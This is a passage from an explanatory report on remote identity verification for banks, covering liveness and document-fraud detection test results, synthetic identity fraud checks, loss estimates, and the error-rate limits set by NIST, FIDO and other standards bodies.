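In the first two tasks, one in office lighting and the other in very low light, a member of staff guided each volunteer, reviewed the picture and asked for another if necessary. In the third, volunteers followed on-screen instructions without help, and an app took the picture automatically once it found a face of the right size in the middle of the frame. The third task is closest to what a bank's customer does at home. All volunteers did it, and about half did the first two.

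| Situation | Median refusal rate | Average refusal rate | Products under 3% on all three phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 0% | 4% | 7 of 9 |
| Automatic capture, no staff | 2% | 8% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff | 4% | 14% | 1 of 9 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few products did very badly. One rejected up to 44% of genuine selfies even in office light. Another rejected none in office light but up to 21% with automatic capture, so a test with staff on hand would have shown no false rejections.

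The researchers estimated the effect on a typical product with a statistical model that accounts for differences between products and between phones. Low light multiplied the odds of a refusal by about four, and automatic capture multiplied them by about two. A product that refuses 1.4% of genuine people in office light would therefore refuse 5.4% in low light and 2.8% with automatic capture. The vendors had set their products to refuse 1%, so a typical product came close to its target only in the easiest of the three situations.

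The model's estimated refusal rate also varies widely by product. In office light, it is 0.3% for a product one standard deviation better than the typical one and 6.3% for a product one standard deviation worse. Differences between phones were nearly as large.

Most people applying after dark would probably fare better than the volunteers in the low-light test, where the light measured at most 20 lux, dimmer than an ordinary living room in the evening. The doubling under automatic capture is more relevant to banks, but automation may not be the only cause. The light in that part of the test was as bright as in the office setting, but it was warmer in colour and came from a different angle.

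### Why a certificate may not predict performance

Vendors often advertise laboratory certificates with perfect scores. Identy.io reports that its face software accepted no spoofs and refused no genuine attempts in tests by iBeta, a laboratory that checks products against the international standard. In the Rally, the software refused 6% of genuine attempts on iPhones. Incode reports the same scores at iBeta's highest level. It obtained them two to three months after the Rally, in which its passive system missed the threshold for spoofs.

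These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Incode says it kept developing its software after submitting a version to the Rally, so the laboratory may have tested a better one. If the laboratory made only a few dozen genuine attempts, chance could also explain part of the difference.

Howard and colleagues' results also suggest that a product can have a refusal rate near zero when someone checks the lighting and the picture, then perform badly when customers use it on their own. Unless a certificate's test included poor light, unaided users and a range of phones, its score is weak evidence of how the product will perform in those conditions. Vendors can also train their software on public collections of test images, which makes it score better on those images than on new ones.

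SAIC argues that buying a system to satisfy a compliance requirement doesn't guarantee that it will perform acceptably, and recommends independent tests before and during use. SAIC sells such tests, and its laboratory carried out the low-light study. But the study describes its method and gives results for every combination of product and phone, so readers can judge the findings for themselves.

A bank can do some of this testing cheaply by asking a few hundred employees and their relatives to complete the check at home, on their own phones, and counting how many genuine people the software rejects. This would show whether the product works only under supervision, but it would not measure security.

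### The price of stopping more spoofs

Liveness software usually has a threshold, as face matchers do, and a stricter setting stops more impostors but also refuses more genuine users. The best products reduce this trade-off. In Homeland Security's earlier round, two passive systems stopped every attack, but one missed the usability standard on one of the three phones and the other missed it on all three, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

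Products that handle poor pictures badly can weaken security indirectly. Genuine applicants far outnumber impostors, so a bank hears mostly from genuine customers who were rejected. Howard and colleagues warn that this puts pressure on the bank to relax the threshold for everyone, which can let through spoofs that the software would have caught at the old setting.

Vendors rarely publish error rates at more than one threshold, but *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) reports them for software that detects fake identity cards. Two German research institutions and Facephi, a Spanish company, organised the competition. Entrants submitted software without seeing the test set, which contained 23,851 images of cards from four Latin American countries. Some images showed genuine cards, and the rest showed printed copies, cards displayed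 on screens or cards with altered content.

The competition had two tracks. In the first, entrants trained their software on 12,000 images supplied by the organisers, all based on invented people. In the second, they could use any data they had. The winners' results show how quickly the cost of security rises:

| Share of fakes passed | Genuine images refused, winner with supplied data | Genuine images refused, winner with own data |
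|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 24.4% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 61.0% | 23.0% |

Suppose a bank uses Incode's system, the better of these two, to check 10,000 genuine cards and 100 fakes like those in the test. Tightening the threshold to let through five fakes instead of ten would mean refusing about 650 more genuine cards, or 130 for each extra fake stopped. Tightening it again to let through only one would add about 1,400 more refusals, or roughly 350 for each extra fake. At some point it becomes cheaper to leave the threshold alone and send doubtful cases to a person or ask for a different kind of evidence.

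These figures describe single images. The organisers scored any processing error as a detected attack, so the figures don't separately count cards that the software couldn't process. Some entries took one or two minutes per image, which is too slow for a customer waiting to open an account.

### Why realistic test documents are scarce

The gap between the two winners suggests that access to genuine documents matters a great deal. Incode trained its system on about 130,000 images of authentic documents, mostly from real use, and 88,000 fakes. The other winner, Dragons, had only 3,000 "genuine" images, all of plastic cards that the organisers had printed with invented details.

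The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tracks appear to have classified some test images differently. Tapia and colleagues list 8,000 genuine images and 5,969 printed fakes for the first track, but 5,000 and 8,969 for the second. The total is the same, so 3,000 images seem to have counted as genuine in the first track and as fakes in the second. Software that had learned from the supplied data to accept printed plastic cards may have been penalised for doing so in the second track.

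The organisers' own systems in the second track allow a cleaner comparison. They measured each by its equal error rate, the point at which the shares of fakes passed and genuine images refused are the same:

| Training data for the organisers' systems | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Private genuine images and private fakes | 6.1% |
| Private genuine images and public fakes | 7.1% |
| Private and public images of both kinds | 8.9% |

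Replacing private fakes with public ones made little difference, and adding public images to a large private collection didn't help. The first of these systems nearly tied with Incode's, which had an equal error rate of 6.4%. Both systems relied on large private collections of genuine documents, which few academic researchers could obtain.

Large training sets did not guarantee low error rates in the second track. One entrant used about 140,000 images, mostly of Chilean cards, and had an equal error rate of 24%. Another used about 136,000 images from public collections and had an equal error rate of 35%. In the first track, entrants did worst on cards from a country missing from the supplied training data. A bank with customers from many countries should therefore ask which documents a product was trained on, as well as how many images were used.

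Even so, the field has improved. The best entrant in the previous year's competition had an equal error rate of 21.9% on the same test images.

For legal and privacy reasons, researchers can't publish thousands of real passports. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) reviewed public datasets of identity documents released from 2019 to 2025 and found a persistent "Reality Gap" between them and the conditions in which identity checks operate. They also tested publicly available models on artificial identity cards that the models had not seen. Even the best model accepted more than 25% of the fakes at settings meant to favour security. Commercial products trained on real documents may do considerably better, but outsiders don't have the documents needed to test them.

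One response is to make better artificial documents. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *IDSPACE* that looking realistic is not enough, because a test with artificial cards will give the wrong error rate if a fraud detector accepts a genuine card but rejects its artificial equivalent. They therefore adjusted their software until existing fraud detectors gave similar verdicts on artificial documents and on a few samples of the documents being imitated. They report that this made test results 15–45% more consistent than earlier methods did, and they released 359,240 artificial documents of ten European types.

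This could make testing cheaper, especially for groups and document types that are hard to recruit for. But at least some of the samples came from MIDV-2020, a collection of mock documents that researchers made by hand, and close agreement with those doesn't guarantee agreement with worn licences photographed at home. The artificial fakes also cover only two kinds of altered text. Xie and colleagues left out altered portraits because other test collections already exist for them. A product could do well on this set and still miss the kind of fraud described in the Hong Kong cases.

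### What the public tests leave out

The public tests of spoof detection cover presentation attacks, in which a fake is shown to a camera. The Rally's liveness track and the round before it both used these attacks. The test of passive liveness software that NIST published in 2023 also covered only physical spoofs, and Tapia and colleagues state that their competition included no injection attacks.

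An injection test is harder to run than a test of stored pictures. The defence depends partly on whether the app and phone can establish that the images came from the camera, so testers need the complete product and not just the software that judges a picture. Identy.io makes a similar argument for controlling the capture process. It says its own product prevents injection but gives no error rate.

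The two defences overlap somewhat. Schuckers notes that random challenges, such as coloured light, may help against both physical spoofs and injected deepfakes, and that the difference lies in how testers evaluate the defences. A product that resists a mask may still fail against a digital forgery that can respond to the challenge.

In June 2026 Schuckers listed the international standard for detecting injection attacks, ISO/IEC 25456, as still under development. Until testers agree on which attacks to include and how to count them, one vendor's 99% detection rate may come from a much easier test than another's 95%. A bank could hire an independent laboratory to test its own app confidentially, which would give it a usable figure without revealing weaknesses to attackers.

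## What is a synthetic identity, and which checks can catch one?

A synthetic identity is an invented person assembled from real and made-up details. Even perfect liveness detection would miss many, because the face in front of the camera may be real. The most direct test is to ask the authority that issued an identity number whether the number, name and date of birth belong to the same person. Firms also look for a long history of records, but this can reject real people who have few, such as recent immigrants and young adults.

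### Invented people and stolen identities

Firms used to define synthetic identity fraud in different ways, so they counted it inconsistently. In 2020 the US Federal Reserve convened 12 fraud experts to agree on a definition. Their definition, given in the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined*, is using a combination of personal information "to fabricate a person or entity" and commit a dishonest act for personal or financial gain. Firms can choose whether to use it.

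People use synthetic identities for more than loan fraud. Some invent an identity to hide a bad credit history. Others use one to get a job, a flat or a bank account they couldn't get under their own details, and intend to pay their bills. A bank that looks only at unpaid loans will miss many of these cases.

In traditional identity theft, by contrast, the criminal assumes a real person's whole identity. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, a chapter of its identity guidelines, lists synthetic identities, identity theft and injected deepfake video as separate threats. A criminal can use a computer-generated face to deceive a camera in either kind of fraud. The man convicted in the ABN AMRO case used doctored images with real people's documents, so he committed identity theft. Someone applying under an invented name might show their own face. A bank therefore can't use a deepfake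 detector to check whether the name on an application belongs to a real person.

### Why matching records and a matching selfie are not enough

The Federal Reserve's *Is the Customer Real or Synthetic?* warns that fraudsters can forge documents and get false identities into public records. A bank may therefore find the same name, address and birth date in several databases even though the person doesn't exist. If one false claim has spread to ten databases, their agreement is no better evidence than a single entry. The number of matching records matters less than whether any of them comes from someone who checked that the person was real.

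A victim of identity theft will often notice a strange bill or a debt collector's letter, but when the person is invented, there may be nobody to complain. The US Government Accountability Office says in *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), an audit for Congress, that synthetic identities can go unnoticed for years and that lenders may record the eventual loss as ordinary bad debt.

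A synthetic identity can still harm a real person if it uses their Social Security number. Finextra's *Fed paper examines synthetic identity payments fraud* lists refused disability benefits, rejected tax returns and errors in health records among the consequences. According to a 2018 US law quoted by CDIA, a trade association for credit reporting companies, the fraud disproportionately affects minors and recent immigrants.

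A selfie check can't show whether an identity exists. A counterfeit licence with an invented name and the applicant's own portrait can pass, as can a victim's card with a swapped portrait, because the portrait matches the applicant's face in both cases. In Temoshok and colleagues' terms, verification is useful only once validation has tied the document to a real person, and a more accurate face matcher doesn't improve validation.

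A selfie check can help catch synthetic identities because the applicant must show a face, and the provider can search for that face under other names.

### What each countermeasure establishes

| Check | What a clear result establishes | Genuine people it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by the issuer | The name, number and birth date belong together in the issuer's records | People whose record contains an error or a former name |
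| Death records | The issuer or another source has no record that this person died | People wrongly recorded as dead |
| Age of a phone or other account | The account has existed for some time | People who have just arrived in the country or changed their number |
| Search for the same face under other names | The provider has not found this face in its own files | Twins and lookalikes |

**Confirmation by the issuer.** The Social Security Administration issues the numbers that US banks generally use to identify customers. Since 2020 it has let financial firms check an applicant's name, number and date of birth against its records. The applicant must give written consent, which can be signed electronically. According to the agency's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*, the firm receives a "yes" or "no", with a warning if the records show that the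 holder has died.

A "yes" means that the issuer has a record with these details, not that the applicant is the person in the record. A thief with all of a victim's true details would also get a "yes". GAO notes that the agency's user agreement contains this caveat and forbids firms from advertising the service as identity verification. The service is therefore good at catching invented combinations of details, but a bank still needs a validated document and a face comparison to catch stolen identities.

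A "no" is harder to interpret because it could mean fraud, a typing error or a name that differs from the one on file. Ten of the 16 firms and other industry participants GAO interviewed said that getting only a yes or no limited the service's usefulness. One had restricted its use of the service because false mismatches could lead it to turn away legitimate customers.

The agency at first resisted giving fuller answers, partly because it feared they would help fraudsters. It changed its position in 2025, and Kratovil (2025), in *eCBSV is Giving Us More Data*, announced in July that firms would be able to see whether the name, birth date or number had failed to match. That should help a woman who recently married and applied under her new name. If only the name fails, the bank can ask for a marriage certificate, which wouldn't explain a mismatched number.

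An applicant may not learn why she was refused. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* tells identity providers to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct. This protects other people's data, but someone who mistyped her birth date may see only a general refusal. She then depends on a reviewer who can see the mismatch and ask her about it.

Cost has also limited use of the service. Several participants told GAO that they had cut back as fees rose and mainly checked higher-risk customers or products. The agency lowered its fees in April 2025. The smallest subscription costs $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks, or at least 51 cents each. A firm that used all 200 million checks in the largest subscription would pay about three cents each. Small banks therefore pay much more per applicant than large ones, unless they use a service provider that gets a better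 rate.

Phone companies and other non-financial firms have been unable to use the service. According to GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2024), a page GAO has updated since the audit, the agency produced a plan in January 2026 to admit other users by June. The agency's own page lists only financial firms and their service providers as eligible, so it is unclear whether the plan went ahead.

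The death-records check that NIST requires can catch an application that uses a dead person's details, but not one in the name of a wholly invented person, who has no death record.

NIST recommends checking the age of a phone or account but doesn't require it. A phone number that has belonged to the same subscriber for eight years is some reassurance, but a new one shows very little. The check is therefore more useful for deciding who needs a closer look than whom to refuse.

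A one-to-many face search can catch an applicant who uses several names, which record checks can't do if each name has consistent records. It covers only the collection of faces that the provider searches, so it can't recognise someone on their first application. NIST makes the search optional and limits its error rate.

These checks test different things, so a bank gains more from combining two of them than from buying a second database of the same kind. The issuer check and the selfie check work particularly well together if the document is genuine, because the issuer check establishes that the identity exists and the selfie check establishes that the applicant is the person on the document.

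### Why loss estimates vary so much

Estimates of synthetic identity fraud in the United States range from $182 million to $20 billion. GAO collected three of these estimates. *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the latest figure from the credit bureau TransUnion.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $182 million in 2021 | Suspicious activity that financial firms reported as synthetic identity fraud | US Treasury, via GAO |
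| $6 billion in 2016 | Estimated losses | Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, via GAO |
| $20 billion in 2020 | Estimated losses | A study the Boston Fed cited, via GAO |
| $2.4 billion at the end of June 2026 | Potential losses to lenders | TransUnion, via Pogorelec |

The $182 million comes from about 3,000 reports and almost certainly understates the fraud, because a firm can report a synthetic identity only if it realises that the customer never existed. In the same year, according to *Distance from the Truth* (2026), financial firms filed about 1.6 million identity-related reports covering $212 billion of suspicious activity, so only about one in 500 used the synthetic label.

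Reports may understate losses from synthetic identity fraud. One prosecution involved more than 7,000 synthetic identities and 25,000 credit cards, with confirmed losses of more than $200 million. That is more than the whole US financial system reported for 2021, although the losses in the case may have built up over several years.

The $20 billion figure has the opposite weakness. The Federal Reserve gave it official standing by repeating it at the launch of a set of guides to this fraud. But FiVerity's *Federal Reserve Launches SIF Mitigation Toolkit* says that the company's own research into the size of the problem went into those guides, so the estimate probably came from FiVerity, which sells fraud detection and benefits from a large number. The apparent rise from $6 billion to $20 billion in four years may therefore be due as much to a change in who made the estimate as to growth in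 fraud.

TransUnion estimates lenders' exposure to synthetic identities, not their losses. In its 2023 analysis, it added up the credit available to the synthetic identities it had detected, across car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured loans. An invented customer with a $10,000 limit who has spent $500 would add $10,000 to such a total, as would a genuine customer with the same limit whom TransUnion's model had mistaken for an invented one. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) says that its estimates cover only some kinds of credit and that the true exposure may be larger.

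TransUnion's estimates are still the best guide to the recent trend, because one company produces them all. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) put exposure at $3.2 billion in mid-2024 and more than $3.3 billion at the end of that year. It then fell by more than a quarter to the 2026 figure. Lenders may be stopping more invented applicants, or TransUnion may have changed its model. Payments Dive quoted a Boston Fed official in 2025 as "not overly concerned that synthetic's going to run away", even with generative AI available to criminals, and the figures so far are consistent with that view.

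### Genuine people who look invented

A synthetic identity's credit report may look like that of someone who has never applied for credit, according to the Federal Reserve's *Validating Identities Through Alternative Data*. The guide suggests looking at other traces, such as utility bills, voter registration and social media. It says that having no online profile could indicate higher risk, but that a legitimate applicant may also have few of these traces.

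The extra data will often be missing for the same people. A 19-year-old who lives with her parents probably has no credit history, utility bill or property record. A recent immigrant may have decades of records in another country but none available to an American scoring model, and non-citizens generally can't register to vote. Counting each missing record as a separate warning sign would exaggerate the risk, because the gaps all have the same innocent cause.

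The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes the main official estimate of how many people have no credit record. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, put the number at 7.0 million, or 2.7% of adults, in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record that a widely used type of scoring model could not score. Most of these records showed no recent activity, so this group includes many people who have borrowed in the past.

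Older figures still circulate and are much too high. In 2015 the bureau estimated that 26 million adults had no credit record in 2010. The corrected figure is 13.5 million, because the original data left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) gives 7 million people without a record and 25 million with thin files. These figures and the adult population it gives, 258 million, match the bureau's 2020 estimates, so they are probably not a newer count.

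The bureau estimates the number of adults without credit records by subtracting the number of records from the number of adults in the census data, so each invented person with a lasting credit file lowers the estimate by one. The true number is therefore probably a little above 7 million, though other errors in the count could matter more.

Even with these modest percentages, a fraud check can refuse far more genuine applicants than invented ones. Suppose 100,000 people apply to a bank, 100 of them are invented, and the genuine applicants resemble the adult population. A rule that refused everyone without a credit record would turn away about 2,700 genuine people to stop at most 100 invented ones. If the rule also covered people with unscorable records, it would turn away about 12,500 genuine people. Real scoring models use more information and should do much better, but a bank that relies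 heavily on missing history will still refuse genuine people for this reason, though fewer of them.

No published figure appears to show how often synthetic-identity checks reject genuine people with few records. The bureau's update doesn't break down its estimates by age or other characteristics, and GAO gives no rate for false mismatches in the Social Security service.

The closest evidence comes from a vendor, Equifax. Its *Synthetic Identity Fraud Trends in the Automotive Industry* (2026) reports that among car loan accounts in the top credit tier, 7.9% of those with high synthetic-risk scores were at least 90 days late, compared with 0.3% of those with low scores. Accounts with high scores were clearly riskier, but about 92% of them were not seriously late. Some of these may belong to invented people who are still paying and others to genuine customers, and payment data alone can't separate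 them.

Lenders may soon rely on such scores more openly. In October 2026 TransUnion launched a synthetic-identity score that lenders can also use to explain a refusal under US credit reporting law, according to *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores* (McConvey, 2026). If a genuine applicant with few records gets a bad score, confirmation from the Social Security Administration could quickly counter it, since a Social Security record doesn't depend on ever having borrowed money. Immigrants who don't have a Social Security number yet can't use this check and will need a bank willing to examine a foreign passport or other documents.

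## What error rates do technical standards allow?

NIST sets the most detailed limits. Its guidelines for US federal services allow a face matcher to miss up to one genuine match in 100, and document software to reject up to one genuine document in ten. The FIDO Alliance sets its own limits for products it certifies. The international standards on liveness detection and demographic testing describe how to measure errors but don't set limits on them.

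### NIST's limits

Temoshok and colleagues set the following limits in July 2025:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | 1 in 10,000 or better |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 1 in 100 or better |
| Spoofs accepted by liveness detection and face matching together (IAPAR) | Below 0.07 (7%) |
| Fraudulent documents accepted (DFAR) | 0.1 (10%) or less |
| Genuine documents rejected (DFRR) | 0.1 (10%) or less |
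| One-to-many searches that wrongly identify someone | At most 1 in 1,000, with manual review before any refusal |

These limits bind US federal services and the companies that verify identities for them. They do not bind banks, whose duties come from anti-money-laundering law, but a bank can write the same limits into its contract with a vendor.

The limit on one-to-many searches is stricter than it looks, because each search compares the new face with every face on file. If each comparison had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, a search of 1,000 faces would produce at least one false match about 10% of the time, and a search of 100,000 faces almost always would. The matcher would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million to keep wrong identifications to one in 1,000 searches of 100,000 faces. Testing on a small collection would therefore be far too easy, and NIST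 requires the test collection to be at least 90% as large as the one the provider uses or plans to use.

NIST limits how many spoofs may get through, but not how many genuine people liveness detection may refuse or what share of genuine applicants the whole process may reject. A service exactly at the limits for documents and face matching would reject 10.9% of genuine applicants at those two steps (1 − 0.90 × 0.99), assuming independent errors and no retries. Refusals by liveness detection and documents the software cannot process would add to that figure.

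The best face matchers already meet these limits, but few document checkers do. In Homeland Security's Rally, five of 16 matching systems met goals identical to NIST's limits for false matches and false non-matches, even on their worst combination of phone and issuing state. Only one of seven document systems met both thresholds in its track. Liveness results are harder to compare because the Rally published APCER, which doesn't account for spoofs the face matcher would catch. Paravision, Idemia and Identy.io passed at most 3.3% of the spoofs they were worst at detecting, well under NIST's 7%. The next-best passive system passed nearly 14%, so a face matcher would have to catch half of those for it to meet the limit. The best complete product in the General Services Administration study rejected 10.5% of genuine volunteers, roughly what NIST's limits would permit.

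### Testing, publication and injection attacks

A provider must have independent bodies periodically test its face matching and attack detection software, including how well it works for different demographic groups. The provider must also assess the software in conditions close to those of the real service, with the kinds of users and devices it expects. For document software, Temoshok and colleagues only recommend independent testing, but the provider must still run realistic tests on every type of document it accepts. Stricter requirements for document software would make more sense, since those products differ most and perform worst.

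Providers must publish their results for both kinds of software, though a summary is enough for biometrics if it covers NIST's measures and the groups tested. If providers fully complied, the public would learn much more than it did from the Rally, because vendors there could stay anonymous.

For injection attacks, NIST requires safeguards but sets no maximum error rate. The provider must use technical controls that increase its confidence that a real camera produced the images, and must examine all images and video for signs of forgery. It must test its automated forgery detection on both forged and genuine material and record how many forgeries the software misses. Client agencies can ask for that figure, but the provider does not have to publish it. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that live document capture and liveness detection offer some protection against injection attacks but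 cannot stop all of them.

For video interviews, staff must also learn to recognise manipulated video, and the session must include unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move. Insisting on a particular movement could exclude people who cannot make it, as the blink test excluded Pragya Prasun, unless the interviewer can choose a different request.

### The 25% rule

NIST also requires that a biometric check perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole. In NIST's example, a matcher with an overall FNMR of 0.6% may have an FNMR of at most 0.75% for any group. The same rule applies to false matches, so if the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, no group's rate may exceed 1.25 in 10,000. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and must use the same threshold for everyone.

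Because the rule is relative, it can favour the worse product. Suppose one matcher wrongly rejects 0.1% of all users and 0.2% of those over 60, while another wrongly rejects 0.9% of all users and 1.1% of those over 60. The first breaks the rule because its rate for older users is double its overall rate. The second complies because its rate for older users is about 22% above its overall rate, within the 25% limit. Yet the second is more than five times as likely to wrongly reject an older applicant. An agency choosing between them should compare the rates as well as the ratios.

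The rule addresses a much larger gap in false matches. The Innovatrics algorithm in Grother's example had an overall FMR of three in 100,000, but its rate for young Kenyan women was more than 150 times as high. Grother's groups combined region of birth with age and sex, so they were narrower than the ones NIST's rule names. Broader groups would show smaller gaps. The result also depends on which strangers the tester pairs, and the rule itself doesn't specify that.

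The rule applies only to biometrics, even though document checks probably cause most wrongful rejections. Document software could reject one group's cards twice as often as everyone else's without breaking the rule.

### How many people would it take to prove compliance?

Proving that a matcher meets the 25% rule takes far more people than most tests include. The following estimate is this report's own calculation, not NIST's.

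Suppose one group has a true FNMR of 0.6% and another has 0.75%, the most that NIST's example allows. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (its significance level). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent comparisons needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

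With *p*₁ = 0.006 and *p*₂ = 0.0075, *n* is roughly 47,000.

The tester needs so many comparisons because the errors are rare. In 47,000 comparisons, the first group would produce about 280 false non-matches and the second about 350, and chance alone could easily move either total by 30. For the comparisons to be independent, each person can in practice contribute only one, because someone with a faded licence portrait is likely to fail again on the next attempt. The tester would therefore need about 94,000 people for two groups. The General Services Administration study had 3,991 people, and the Rally's matching track had 1,632.

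Even if the tester already knew the overall rate exactly and had to measure only one group, the test would need about 22,000 people. If the group's true rate were 0.7%, which complies, distinguishing it from 0.75% would take about 450,000 comparisons in each of two groups.

With a small sample, whether a matcher appears to comply depends largely on chance. In a test with 80 people in each group and one comparison per person, a single error gives a group a measured rate of 1.25%, which is over the 0.75% limit in NIST's example, so only a group with no errors passes. A group whose true rate is 0.6% would fail about 38% of the time, while one whose true rate is 1.5%, twice the limit, would pass about 30% of the time.

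Testing the rule for false matches needs even more comparisons but far fewer people. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1.25 in 10,000 takes about 2.8 million comparisons in each group. About 1,700 people could supply that many, because the tester can compare each selfie with everyone else's document. The comparisons are not independent, since every face appears in thousands of them. The real requirement is therefore higher, but a large laboratory test could still meet it.

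NIST also requires providers to test under realistic conditions. Running the matcher on a large archive of passport or visa photographs can measure false non-matches in many people, but it gives little evidence of how the matcher handles selfies taken at home on old phones. Since a provider usually can't make a test both very large and very realistic, its claim to meet the 25% rule is more believable if it publishes the number of people in each group and a confidence interval for each rate.

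### The FIDO Alliance's face programme

The FIDO Alliance certifies products that compare a selfie with an identity document. Certification is voluntary, and vendors use it mainly to reassure customers. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) offers two levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the accuracy test | 25 | 100 |
| Strangers accepted | Below 1% | Below 1 in 3,000 |
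| Genuine users rejected, portrait photographed from the document | Below 7% | Below 7% |
| Genuine users rejected, portrait read from a chip | Below 7% | Below 5% |
| Spoofs accepted | At most 7% of any type and below 4% overall | At most 7% of any type and below 4% overall |

The first two error rates count whole transactions, each of which may include several attempts. A transaction in which the system never captures a usable selfie counts as a rejection, so the 7% covers more kinds of failure than NIST's 1%, which counts only face comparisons. The laboratory must also show that the upper end of an 80% confidence interval is below the limit, so a product whose measured rate is just under 7% will fail. Level 1 vendors must supply their own data showing that they accept no more than one stranger in 10,000, because a test with 25 people cannot establish that.

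The 7% limit on spoofs matches NIST's, and the 4% overall limit is stricter. Even so, 7% is high when an attacker can keep trying. FIDO requires products to stop after five transactions, but a spoof with a 7% chance each time would have a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in five, if the results were independent.

Certified products may do much better than the limits, partly because vendors aim well below them to avoid failing by chance. In July 2024 the FIDO Alliance (2024) issued a Level 1 certificate to the British company iProov for software that rejected 0.14% of genuine users, a fiftieth of the permitted rate, accepted 0.021% of strangers and accepted no spoofs. But a rejection rate that low implies at least 700 transactions, and if the laboratory used the minimum of 25 people, each made nearly 30. So many attempts by so few people would be weak evidence of how the product handles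 the variety of faces and documents a bank encounters.

A FIDO certificate also does not prove that a product meets NIST's limits. iProov's software accepted 0.021% of strangers, or about one in 4,800, while NIST allows one false match in 10,000. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the first is measured per transaction and the second per comparison, so an agency would need to see further test results.

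**Demographic groups.** FIDO set a ceiling instead of a ratio because samples can be small. In an optional test with at least 245 people, the product must reject fewer than 6% of genuine users in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin tone groups. The groups can be as small as about 50 people. FIDO used simulations to choose 6%, so that a product would have less than a 5% chance of failing because of a random difference.

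This test is practical, but it can detect only large problems. A product that rejected 0.5% of people with light skin and 4% of people with dark skin could pass, although that gap is far larger than NIST's rule allows. The test also doesn't measure false acceptances, where NIST found the widest gaps between groups.

The vendor must document its defences against injection attacks, and the laboratory checks the documentation, but no one has to attack the product. According to the requirements, future drafts may include penetration testing, in which the laboratory would try to break in. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification*, a page promoting the programme, lists injection attacks and bias among the threats that certification tests for. This overstates what a certificate guarantees under the January 2025 requirements. A buyer should ask which version of the requirements applied and whether the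 product took the optional demographic test.

### The FIDO Alliance's document programme

The draft of version 2.0 of FIDO's document requirements sets the same 10% limits as NIST but adds a margin for chance. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval must be below 10% for both the share of genuine documents rejected and the share of fraudulent documents accepted. By the usual approximation, software tested on 100 genuine cards passes if it rejects five (an upper end of 9.3%) but fails if it rejects six (10.7%). NIST's limit would allow ten rejections if a provider simply compared the measured rate with it.

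These figures are not final. The FIDO Alliance describes them in the draft as examples that its working group still needs to discuss.

The tests include crude, moderately skilled and expert forgeries, and the software must accept fewer than 10% of each kind. They leave out forgeries of the quality a state or large criminal organisation could produce. The draft is inconsistent about photocopies of genuine cards: one part leaves out whether the original card is present, while another requires laboratories to test photocopies and printouts as fakes. NIST's guidelines clearly require providers to check that the card is physically present. The FIDO tests do not cover human review, so a product that sends many doubtful cards to staff may perform quite differently in use.

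### Standards from ISO, CEN and ETSI

Three other bodies publish standards that matter here. ISO develops international standards, often jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. CEN is a European standards organisation, and ETSI is the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Their documents do different jobs from NIST's and FIDO's:

| Standard | Subject | Limit or test method? | Status |
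|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO face programme | Selfie matching and liveness | Limits | In use; version 4.1 dates from January 2025 |
| FIDO document programme | Document checks | Limits | In use; version 2.0 in draft, with provisional figures |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Liveness detection | Test method | Published; NIST requires the 2023 edition |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Differences between demographic groups | Test method | Published in 2024 |
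| CEN/TS 18099 | Injection attacks | Test method with graded levels | Published in 2024; an ISO standard based on it is in development |
| ETSI TS 119 461 | Identity proofing for EU trust services | Requirements for the process, including mandatory tests | Version 2.1.1 current; a successor is in draft |

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines measures such as IAPAR and explains how to test and report them. It sets no pass mark, so "compliant with ISO 30107-3" means only that a laboratory used the right method. Vendors that advertise compliance without giving their error rates omit the most useful information. NIST and FIDO use the standard's measures but add the 7% limit themselves.

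ISO/IEC 19795-10 similarly offers several ways to measure differences between groups but sets no limit on how large a difference is acceptable. FIDO uses one of these methods, comparing each group with a fixed benchmark. NIST requires tests to follow the same standard but compares each group with the overall population. Two laboratories can therefore both follow the standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same matcher.

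CEN published **CEN/TS 18099** in November 2024, according to its *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that in July 2026 it was still the only formal specification in operation for testing resistance to injection. The scope of the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), covers guidance on defences and test planning. Laboratories must also check that the product still recognises legitimate users, because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack. The scope leaves physical spoofs to the ISO standard and mentions no maximum error rate.

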